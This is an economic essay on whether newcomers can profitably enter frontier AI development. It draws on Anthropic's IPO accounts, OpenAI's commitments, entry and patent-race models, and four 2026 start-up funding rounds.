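Developers accumulate data, training methods, infrastructure and partly trained models that they can reuse for later versions, which helps explain why investors fund them even though each version soon loses its share of revenue. Zhang and colleagues estimate how long the advantage from these assets lasts by tracking a developer's lead after a release puts it ahead of its main rivals. The lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, compared with 96 per cent for a version's share of revenue. The extra revenue the developer gained seems to last even longer than the lead, because customers move on to its later versions.

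A successful newcomer's value therefore depends mostly on what it can do next. A newcomer that reaches the frontier once and then runs out of money owns a version that will have lost half its share in three months, plus some know-how that a buyer might want. One that can keep releasing models is closer to a normal business. An investor can use this to check the $20 billion figure. If a newcomer's annualised revenue is $1 billion one month after launch, it can expect its model to bring in $400 million to $650 million over its lifetime, which leaves at most $390 million at a 60 per cent gross margin. The remaining $19.6 billion or more has to come from future models.

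### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic offers the best evidence of what those later models can earn. It was a newcomer in 2021, and it had to publish its accounts before it went public in November 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
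|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The last row comes from Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, and includes computing for research, training and serving customers. At the start of 2025 the figure was about 40 cents. Sacra cautions that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, but it does set an upper limit on one of the costs that determine it. All of Anthropic's computing cost 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, so the computing used to serve customers must have cost less than that.

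Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the expenses behind the operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The headline net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, are an even poorer guide to the business, because investors had lent Anthropic money that could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the rising value of those notes as a loss.

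These results support Amodei's argument much better than GPT-5 does. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered all its operating costs, including research for models it had not yet released. Its research spending has been rising quickly, so the models on sale that quarter had almost certainly cost less to develop than the ones it was working on, and the same revenue could have paid for them too. The accounts show that a former newcomer can sell frontier models without losing much money, but they don't give figures for individual models, and a company growing this fast can cover costs that a slower one couldn't.

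*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On those figures, the company has used up about $10 billion net since it started. That is twenty times our hypothetical entrant's $500 million, but small compared with what Anthropic is now worth.

Anthropic's customers seem to have stayed even as individual versions of Claude lost nearly all their share on OpenRouter within a year. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. Sacra puts their share of revenue at 74 per cent.

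Anthropic's position still depends on having one of the best models. Mowshowitz links its slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's and others', although seasonal effects may also have contributed. Nolan notes that discounts and lower prices on new versions cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that prices on OpenRouter fall when new models arrive, but hardly fall for models already on sale.

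The other risk is Anthropic's contracts. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers who can leave at any time. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If a better model appeared, these customers could spend less the next day, while Anthropic would still owe for the data centres.

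### OpenAI's position

OpenAI is probably much further from profit. Sevilla and colleagues put its annualised revenue at just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. If that tripled over the course of 2026, as it had in earlier years, OpenAI would take in about $36 billion during the year, less than the roughly $50 billion it has committed to computing alone. It has also signed or announced deals for the years ahead that total about $1.15 trillion, according to press reports. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, warns that this total mixes firm contracts with looser agreements, so OpenAI may never have to pay all of it.

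An investor in a newcomer can't assume that reaching the frontier leads to financial results like Anthropic's. OpenAI had the more famous product and far more users, close to a billion on ChatGPT, but a large share of its computing went to people who paid nothing. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses that paid for every use. A newcomer could copy Anthropic's approach, but it would compete with Anthropic for those businesses.

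### What Anthropic's market value shows

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026, several months before its shares began trading. If success were worth that much to a newcomer, an attempt costing $7.3 billion would break even with a chance of success below one per cent. If success were worth $20 billion, the same attempt would need a 36 per cent chance to break even. Much of the optimism about entry comes from using a figure like Anthropic's valuation.

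The valuation shows that the prize can be enormous, and that it can go to a company that didn't exist six years ago. It is good evidence against the view that the incumbents of 2021 had already won. But it reflects forecasts as much as what Anthropic has already achieved. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify it, five to seven times its pace in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent. If the margin stayed below 35 per cent, a fair value would be 70 to 81 per cent lower, or $180 billion to $290 billion.

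Anthropic is the most successful newcomer so far, so using its value as V overstates what a typical successful newcomer would earn. An investor who used that value would have to multiply it by the chance of doing as well as Anthropic, which is much smaller than the chance of reaching the frontier. xAI, for example, reached first place, but the most valuable thing it had to sell afterwards was computing power.

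Anthropic's later investors put in most of the $141 billion and received shares in return, so someone who had funded the first $500 million would own a smaller part of the company today than at the start. For those early investors, V is the value of their remaining stake, not the full $965 billion.

Finally, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation depends partly on its lead over competitors. A successful newcomer would compete for the same customers, so the forecasts behind that valuation would have to be lowered for both companies.

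### The handicaps of arriving late

A newcomer with an equally good model would still earn less from it than an incumbent, because its costs would be higher and its customers harder to reach. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so the cost of serving customers depends largely on the cost of moving data. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, estimates that an entrant buying new Nvidia chips in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents per petabyte of data moved, including the price of the chips. An incumbent that has already recovered the cost of its older H100s pays only 5.4 cents, which covers electricity and operations.

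That makes the entrant's cost 3.2 times as high. Matsuoka expects the ratio to fall to about 1.9 in 2027, when better chips arrive, and then rise again to three or four by the end of the decade. The entrant will eventually pay off its own chips too, but by then the incumbents will have paid off newer ones. In the meantime, an incumbent could set a price between the two costs and make money on every sale while the entrant lost money.

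I think this overstates the handicap at the frontier. While chips are scarce, incumbents have little reason to charge so little, because they could rent their old chips to someone else at a good price. Old chips also have less memory, so they are less suited to the largest models. Matsuoka himself calculates that a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needs about ten H100s but only three of the newer chips. And the two leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of their hardware, so the savings from old chips go mainly to the companies they rent from.

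A newcomer can also rent computing, but it may have to pay more. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, about half of its computing bill. It told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under contracts lasting several years. A start-up that can't commit to paying for several years will probably do no better, since even Anthropic, with billions in cash, has to pay these prices when it needs chips quickly.

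The price a newcomer can charge depends on how close its models come to the best ones. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic took about 42 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter in late May 2026 while processing 11 per cent of the text. Its revenue per word was nearly six times that of all the other companies combined. The best Claude models cost $25 to $30 per million tokens of output, while DeepSeek charged between 9 and 18 cents for V4 Flash. A newcomer a few months behind would probably charge prices closer to DeepSeek's, even if its training had cost almost as much as the leader's. For an investor, V is therefore much smaller under the loose definition of success than under the strict one.

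Incumbents may also make it harder for customers to find an alternative. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that Anthropic could use the money from its listing to buy the makers of software that businesses already use, build Claude into that software and exclude other models. This is only a prediction, but it would matter to a newcomer because a company that buys models through OpenRouter can try a new one in minutes, while one that gets its AI as part of its accounting software might never consider trying another.

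### If AI replaces much paid labour

Even with these handicaps, entry would look attractive if the market became large enough. Many people who run AI companies expect AI to outperform humans at almost every kind of paid work. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer could then earn trillions of dollars, which might far exceed its development costs even if its margins were thin and each model lasted only a few months.

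Anthropic's filing mentions the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers create each year. Lorica objects that this is not the same as revenue available to AI companies, and some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose AI does a quarter of that work, worth $10 trillion a year. If customers pay a tenth of what the work used to cost them, AI developers receive $1 trillion. A newcomer with 5 per cent of that market would earn $50 billion a year, not far below Anthropic's current revenue. If competition drives the price down to a hundredth of the old cost, the newcomer gets $5 billion, and almost all of the gain goes to customers.

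Prices have been falling fast enough to make the second case plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71 per cent a year between early 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, it drops to a tenth in less than two years. The decline doesn't affect the prices of the newest models for a while, so a developer that can replace workers before anyone else might earn a great deal, while one that can do so a year later may earn little for equally useful work.

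This scenario can still account for most of an estimate of expected value. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI will replace much paid labour while the newcomer is in business, and that success would then be worth $1 trillion instead of $20 billion. The average value of success rises to $118 billion, of which $100 billion comes from the labour scenario. An attempt costing $3.1 billion would break even with a 2.6 per cent chance of success, compared with about 15 per cent before. Two investors who agree fully on Anthropic's accounts can therefore disagree about entry because only one of them takes this scenario seriously.

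But the newcomer's chance of success may not be the same in both worlds. AI that can replace most workers can also replace AI researchers, and the incumbents would have it first. Anthropic says in its amended filing that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Such tools also help newcomers, as Mirendil showed when one researcher used AI agents to train a coding model. But a newcomer can use only the models that incumbents choose to sell or that others release openly, while incumbents can use their own best models before anyone else.

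If the newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of success whether or not AI replaces workers, the expected payoff is $5.9 billion, well above the $3.1 billion cost. If its chance falls to 0.5 per cent in the scenario where AI replaces workers, because the incumbents' lead is growing, the expected payoff is $1.4 billion and the attempt loses money on average.

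## How each entrant changes the prospects of the rest

A newcomer's chance of success and the value of success both depend on how many others are trying, but the test pV > C treats them as fixed. An earlier example assumed that the entrant had eleven rivals. But a prize that attracts one investor attracts others, and each new entrant lowers the expected payoff of everyone already there. An investor who assumes no more rivals will come is therefore likely to overestimate the return.

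### A race with one winner

Suppose the winner of a race gets a company worth $20 billion and everyone else gets nothing. Each attempt costs $500 million, all entrants are equally good, and one of them is certain to win. An investor who joins nine existing entrants has a one in ten chance of winning, worth $2 billion, and so an average profit of $1.5 billion. But thirty other investors can make the same calculation. If they all enter, each of the 40 entrants has a 2.5 per cent chance, worth $500 million, and the average profit falls to zero because their combined spending equals the $20 billion prize.

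Economists call this a free-entry equilibrium, because no one in the race would gain by leaving and no one outside it would gain by joining. Entry has pushed each entrant's chance of winning down to the break-even probability. If an attempt costs $5 billion, only four can enter without expecting a loss. A larger prize attracts more entrants but doesn't raise their expected profit. With a $200 billion prize and a cost of $500 million, 400 would enter, and each could expect only to break even. So a forecaster can reasonably expect a huge prize to attract newcomers, but can't conclude from its size that the last of them made a good investment.

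In practice, newcomers start behind the incumbents. If the incumbents together have an 80 per cent chance of winning a $20 billion prize, the newcomers' combined chance is worth $4 billion. That would cover eight attempts at $500 million each, but not a single attempt at $5 billion.

### Patent races

A patent gives the whole reward to whoever finishes first, so economists have used patents to study races of this kind. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay for research at the start and finish at a random date. If each firm spends the same amount, its expected profit is

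V × h ÷ (nh + r) − C

where n is the number of firms, h is each firm's yearly rate of success and r is the discount rate. Without discounting, this reduces to V/n − C, the calculation above.

If the prize is $20 billion, entry costs $500 million, each firm's success rate is 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, firms enter until there are 38, and someone succeeds after about six months on average. With only seven firms, the average wait would be just under three years, but their combined profit would be $12 billion. The other 31 speed up the invention but reduce the combined profit to zero. Seven is the best number if the invention is worth no more to society than to its owner, but the best number is higher if customers gain a lot from having it sooner.

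Loury also let firms choose how much to spend, and concluded that each spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that this depends on when firms pay. If a firm pays as it goes and can stop once someone else has won, having more rivals leads it to spend more. In both versions, each firm spends more than is best for society and too many firms enter. AI developers that rent chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's version, while those that build data centres are closer to Loury's.

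Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level, and that firms may work too fast and take too few risks. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that, under some conditions, a monopolist may profit from acting first to keep potential competitors out.

All three papers assume that past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of success, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Under this assumption, which suits AI badly, a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to the goal than one that has just started, so no firm can pull ahead.

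Experience changes the result, because even a tiny lead can keep a rival out. Suppose two firms would both lose money if they both kept going until one of them won, and one has a month's head start. The leader will be the first to reach the point where carrying on pays even against a rival. From then on it won't quit, so the follower would have to. The follower can foresee this, so it never starts, even though it might have got lucky and finished first.

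This argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final product. A follower that makes the discovery first becomes the favourite, so a follower may find it worth competing for a while. It may also be worth competing when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead.

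Frontier AI looks most like this intermediate case. Developers accumulate experience, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lead shrinks by 40 to 50 per cent a year, which implies that at least half of it remains after a year. But new methods, such as training models to reason at length, have given followers a chance to jump forward, and the leader has changed often. A newcomer may have a reason to compete if it starts several months behind, but at two years behind it probably needs a discovery of its own.

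The assumption of a single winner fits frontier AI less well. The median stay at the top of the rankings is about seven weeks, and no law stops a rival from building an equally good model. Several developers earn billions of dollars at the same time. For now, it makes more sense to ask how many developers can share the market.

### Firms that share a market

In a standard model of a shared market, firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each of N firms earns

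S ÷ (N + 1)²

before paying its fixed cost, here the cost of developing a model. S measures the size of the market. With S at $50 billion, a monopolist earns a quarter of that, or $12.5 billion.

| Firms | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Combined profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2 | $5.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 3 | $3.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
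| 4 | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 9 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

As firms enter, each firm's profit falls faster than its market share because competition also lowers the price. An investor therefore can't judge a third firm's prospects by what the first two earn. If those two earn $5.6 billion each, the third would earn $3.1 billion, and less once a fourth entered. Firms keep entering until there are nine if the fixed cost is $500 million, or two if it is $5 billion.

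The earlier estimates of research compute make a large difference here. Supporting a $700 million final run would cost an estimated $3.1 billion using MiniMax's ratio and $7.3 billion using OpenAI's.

| Cost per entrant | Entrants in a race for $20 billion | Firms sharing a market with S = $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 40 | 9 |
| $3.1 billion | 6 | 3 |
| $5 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $7.3 billion | 2 | 1 |

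Someone who counts only the cost of a training run could therefore expect many firms at the frontier, but would expect very few after adding the cost of all the research, even with the same estimate of the market's size.

### Business stealing

The shared-market formula comes from an example in Mankiw and Whinston (1986), *Free entry and social inefficiency*, which examines whether free entry produces the right number of firms. The paper defines business stealing as existing firms selling less in response to a new entrant. The entrant has no reason to count their loss.

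The ninth firm in the example earns $500 million, which just covers its fixed cost. Its entry lowers the other eight firms' combined profit by $938 million and saves customers $497 million through lower prices. Society therefore gains $59 million before counting the entrant's fixed cost, but loses $441 million once that cost is included. Nine firms enter, although four would be best for society.

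Mankiw and Whinston prove that this bias holds whenever adding firms raises total output but lowers each firm's output, and the price is at least the cost of producing one more unit. Free entry then brings in at least the best number of firms, or at worst one fewer, because the number of firms must be whole. In their example, free entry brings seven firms into a market that would do best with three, and 26 into one that would do best with eight.

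Product variety can reverse the result. If a newcomer offers something different that customers value, it may create benefits that it can't turn into profit, so too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston found that either effect can be stronger, depending on how customers value variety and how firms compete.

AI has some of both. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a frontier version's lost market share to better versions from rivals, which is strong evidence of business stealing. But some of those customers got a more capable model, and the simple example leaves out that benefit because it assumes identical products. A newcomer that takes customers from existing developers by releasing a similar model probably adds little value, but one that releases an open-weight model for companies that can't send their data to an outside developer may add much more value than it earns.

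### When competitors sell at cost

Fiercer competition can leave the market with fewer firms. If two firms sell identical products and each can serve every customer, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price covers only the cost of serving customers, with nothing left to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A second firm that foresees it will stay out, even if training is quite cheap, and the first can charge a monopoly price.

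In Mankiw and Whinston's version of this case, free entry brings in too few firms. With S at $50 billion and a fixed cost of $500 million, a second firm would force the price down and make society $5.75 billion better off, net of that cost. No profit-seeking investor would fund the firm, because it would lose the whole $500 million.

AI seemed close to this situation in 2024. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compared the four leading developers' best models using a ranking based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. The top model would beat the fourth only 57.7 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92 per cent in under twenty months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Yet 16 laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4, although the theory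 implies that only one firm should have survived.

Part of the explanation is that investors were willing to fund losses in the hope of later profits. The models also differed more than a ranking of short conversations could show, and customers now pay much higher prices for some than for others. A developer without enough chips to serve its existing customers also gains little by undercutting its rivals. OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5 was thin but well above zero. The extreme case is a better guide to what a newcomer would earn from a model that is only as good as a free one.

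### Sunk costs that firms raise themselves

In the examples so far, a larger market holds more firms. With the fixed cost at $5 billion, tripling S from $50 billion to $150 billion raises the number from two to four. This assumes that the cost of competing stays the same while the market grows, which hasn't been true at the AI frontier.

The economist John Sutton studied this problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Technology fixes some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others depend on how much firms choose to spend on research or advertising to attract customers. In a larger market, a better product brings in more additional revenue, so firms have reason to spend more on improvements, and those that don't keep up lose their customers. Existing firms can then end up spending the extra revenue to compete with each other, instead of that revenue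 supporting new firms.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a numerical example of Sutton's model. Firms start to compete on quality once the market reaches a size of 1,000, when it holds about three firms. If costs had stayed fixed, a market ten times as large would hold ten firms. When firms compete by spending on quality, the paper's equations imply fewer than three, and the number never falls below about 2.6 however large the market becomes.

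The result depends on how quickly quality becomes more expensive. In Ford and Stern's example, doubling quality takes roughly four times the spending. If it took a thousand times the spending, firms would stop competing on quality sooner, and a very large market would have room for nearly seven firms. AI is hard to place between these cases because capability has no natural unit. Large improvements have needed many times more computing power, which tends to leave room for more firms, but customers have moved quickly to better models, which tends to reduce the number.

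Evidence from other industries broadly supports Sutton, who examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang tested his predictions in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996) and confirmed most of them. Markets where firms compete through advertising or research tend to be more concentrated, and they gain new firms more slowly as they grow. In relatively large markets, competition in this spending can block entry altogether. None of these industries had costs that grew as fast as those of frontier AI, so the evidence supports the mechanism more than it supports any particular estimate of the number of firms.

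AI fits the theory well in one important respect, because developers choose how much to spend on the next model and have raised that amount as their revenue has grown. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. In the shared-market example, the market still holds only two firms if both S and the $5 billion fixed cost triple, but only one if S triples and the cost quadruples. Korinek and Vipra also weigh rising costs against a growing market, and say it is unclear which will rise faster.

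Customers may still benefit. In Ford and Stern's example, the price rises as the number of firms falls, but quality rises faster, so customers get more for their money. Three frontier developers can therefore serve customers well even if entering would be a bad investment for a fourth.

### The case for natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If training a model costs $5 billion and serving all customers costs $10 billion, one firm spends $15 billion. Two firms that each train a model and serve half the customers spend $20 billion between them.

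Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. Training is expensive, running a trained model is cheap, and the same model can serve many industries, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. It also has a head start in hiring researchers and securing chips and data. It can sell below cost for a while to discourage rivals, though this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary attempt to win users.

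They expected one or a few firms to dominate the frontier, with much stronger competition among less capable models. That matched the market in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market, and Google had 7 per cent.

The leader's advantage soon shrank. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three on the same ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and took xAI's rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. These developments count against the strongest version of the 2023 argument, in which a single early leader keeps its place.

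Two of its assumptions were too strong. Running a frontier model is expensive, and serving users took up about two thirds of the revenue OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model. A single supplier would still save the cost of duplicate research, but its average cost wouldn't keep falling towards zero as it would for ordinary software. The early leader also had fewer lasting advantages than it seemed to have, because chatbots, unlike social networks, benefit only slightly from having more users, and rivals learned OpenAI's methods.

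The weaker version has held up better. By late October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the six best models on Artificial Analysis' revised index, while many more developers were competing some months behind. Vipra and Korinek expected roughly this pattern of a small group of leaders with a crowded field behind them, although the leaders are no longer so secure.

A crowded market can also become concentrated over time. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms lost money for years because each hoped to be the one that survived. Eventually most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. If AI follows the same path, today's competition is like the $20 billion race, except that the prize comes only after the other firms have left.

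AI could also become concentrated for a reason that didn't apply to platforms, which is that the leader can use its best model for research before anyone else can. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let the leader pull further and further ahead, unless progress becomes harder too quickly. The market would then look much more like a race with one winner, and a newcomer would be less likely to overtake the leader.

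### How an incumbent can use openness and price

Incumbents can also act before a newcomer arrives to make entry less attractive, which economists call entry deterrence. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse one way to do this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Their analysis covers two periods. In the first, an incumbent sells model access to a company that builds an application on it. The incumbent chooses a high or low price and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes to make the model easier to adapt. In the second, an entrant offers an equally capable model at the low price.

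Openness encourages the customer to use the incumbent's model more, but it also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt, because the customer can reuse published tools and methods. Using the incumbent's model gives the customer experience that works only with that family of models. When both developers charge the low price in the second period, the customer stays with the incumbent if

strength of learning × amount of use ≥ openness

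The incumbent does best with one of three strategies, depending on how strong this learning is. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the numbers in one of their illustrations, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5. Prices and profits are in the model's units.

| Strength of learning | Strategy | First price | Openness | Customer's later choice | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
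| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the incumbent too much, so it publishes everything, charges the high price and accepts that the customer will leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, it publishes less to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the price to get the customer to use the model heavily, and that experience keeps the customer even though the incumbent publishes a lot.

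In the main model, the entrant arrives whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent is trying to keep its customer rather than prevent entry. Xu and colleagues also examine a version with an entry cost, where the incumbent commits to its price before the entrant decides. The same tactics can then keep the entrant out, because it won't pay to enter if it expects to win no business. Forcing the incumbent to be fully open can let the entrant in, but it can also backfire, because an incumbent that no longer expects to keep the customer has no reason to offer a low price at the start.

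The assumption that models are equally capable fits those behind the frontier better than the leading ones. At the frontier, customers switch mainly because a rival's model is better, so experience with the old model keeps them only if it outweighs that difference. Learning also has little effect on OpenRouter's customers, who switch models easily. It probably has more effect on a company that has spent months testing one model inside its own systems. Xu and colleagues note that the incumbent has more trouble keeping customers if such experience carries over to a new model.

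Incumbents have moved both toward and away from openness, and we can't determine why from the model alone. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. Meta gave away its Llama models but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Safety, the cost of development and fear of copying could each explain a decision to withhold weights.

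A free model can also discourage entry simply because a newcomer whose first model only equals it will struggle to charge enough to recover its training costs. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta as a latecomer that couldn't match the leaders when it released the first Llama, so giving the model away was its best chance of attracting users. This cost Meta little because it earned its money from advertising. But a newcomer with less ambitious plans can benefit from a free model by adapting it instead of training its own.

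### When too many enter

A free-entry equilibrium assumes that investors know how many others will enter. In practice, several start-ups raise money at about the same time, and none can be sure which others will reach the frontier. If twelve firms enter the $50 billion market instead of nine, each earns $296 million before paying its $500 million fixed cost, which leaves it with a loss of $204 million.

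None of the twelve would necessarily leave straight away. The $500 million is a sunk cost, and a firm that closed would also give up the $296 million. Each firm decides whether to stay when it has to pay for its next model. If the cost is still $500 million, three must drop out before the others can break even. If it has doubled and the market hasn't grown, only six can stay. The number of developers just after a wave of investment can therefore be higher than the market can support.

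Some entrants may leave by licensing their technology to a larger company that hires their staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the owners of these start-ups realised that rising costs left room for fewer developers.

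Such deals also encourage later entrants. In the race for $20 billion, an investor who can recover $150 million from a failed $500 million attempt risks only $350 million. The race then attracts 56 entrants instead of 40, provided that buyers will still pay that much when 55 entrants fail at once.

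## Who funds newcomers and what they count as a return

An investor whose only return is a share of the company's profits should stay out of a race that has already attracted too many entrants. But many backers of AI newcomers can gain in other ways. A chip maker can sell chips to the start-up it funds, and a larger company may buy out the investors if the attempt fails. For these backers, the test pV > C becomes

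pV + (1 − p)S + B > C

where S is what the backer recovers after a failure and B is any benefit that comes whether or not the newcomer succeeds. If S and B are large enough, a backer can make money on a newcomer that has almost no chance of reaching the frontier.

### Four funding rounds in 2026

Between August and December 2026, four young companies raised $4.3 billion between them.

| Company | Amount | Lead investors | Suppliers and incumbents that also invested | Aim |
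|---|---|---|---|---|
| River AI | $1.1 billion (August) | General Catalyst, AMP PBC | Nvidia, AMD | Narrower product |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion (October) | Index Ventures, Lux Capital | Nvidia, Alphabet's venture arm GV | Cheaper method |
| Mirendil | $1 billion (November) | Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital | Google | Narrower product |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion (December) | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Alphabet | Narrower product, at least at first |

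None of the four has announced a plan to build a general-purpose model that matches the best, so none is an entrant in the strict sense.

River AI, which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin started, sells a service for adapting open-weight models to a customer's own data. One of its techniques, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. River AI says a customer can finish a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes. It also plans to make hardware for personal AI. According to *River AI raised $1.1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company was four months old when it raised the money and did not disclose a valuation. Its service depends on other developers releasing good open-weight models, so it is closer to a customer of frontier developers than a rival.

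Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train AI with less data and computing power. Co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The company has no product yet but eventually plans to sell its technology to other companies. If those customers include the incumbents, its success would lower their costs too. Its backers have larger ambitions. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains Sequoia Capital's investment as a bet on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, through research that may take five to ten years.

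Mirendil makes tools for AI research. It has turned its cheaply trained coding model into Fern, which can work with up to 10 million tokens at once. It is also testing Lor, a system in which hundreds of AI agents write code and run experiments for days. Discovery Loop also wants to automate experiments, starting with machine-learning research, where Dean says the company will be its own first customer. It has run more than 5,000 rounds of automated improvement on its models and systems, and Dean says its experiments match the scale of those at much larger organisations. Discovery Loop is probably the closest of the four to strict entry, because a company that can automate AI research could later use that ability to build a general model. But *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company has disclosed few details of what it will sell.

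The $4.3 billion would pay for the research compute behind one $700 million final run at MiniMax's ratio ($3.1 billion) but not at OpenAI's ($7.3 billion). So these rounds show that investors will put a billion dollars into a team with little or no revenue, but not that they will fund an attempt to reach the frontier.

### Venture funds

A venture fund expects most of its companies to disappoint. Suppose it puts $50 million into each of twenty start-ups, and each has a 5 per cent chance of returning thirty times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The fund invests $1 billion and gets back $1.5 billion on average, but if the start-ups succeed or fail independently, it loses everything about 36 per cent of the time. A single success pays for the whole fund, so its managers look for companies that could become enormous and have little interest in ones that would reliably double in value.

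Cahn reasons similarly about research, arguing for many bets that each have a low chance of working but together explore more of what is possible. This is a good argument for a portfolio, but an investor can't use it to work out how much to pay for any one bet. The other investors' public explanations don't help with that either. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* opens by observing that with some founders "it doesn't matter what they're building". Public announcements are partly advertising, and the investors may well have made careful private estimates. But an investor who would back the founders whatever they built is not relying on an estimate of V for a particular product.

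A venture fund can also gain before anyone knows whether the company will succeed. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January 2026 and $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). If both valuations include the new money, the January investors bought 12 per cent of the company, and the October sale of a sixth of the company reduced their share to 10 per cent. That share was then worth $600 million, 3.3 times what they had paid nine months earlier, and the company still had nothing on sale.

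An early investor therefore has to predict what later investors will pay, which isn't the same as predicting whether the technology will work. Suppose there is an even chance of another round at 3.3 times the price, and the investor can sell everything in that round. The average profit is then about two thirds of the investment, even if the company later turns out to be worthless. Early investors often can't sell so soon, and a gain on paper can vanish. But a fund can still show that gain to its own investors when it asks them for more money.

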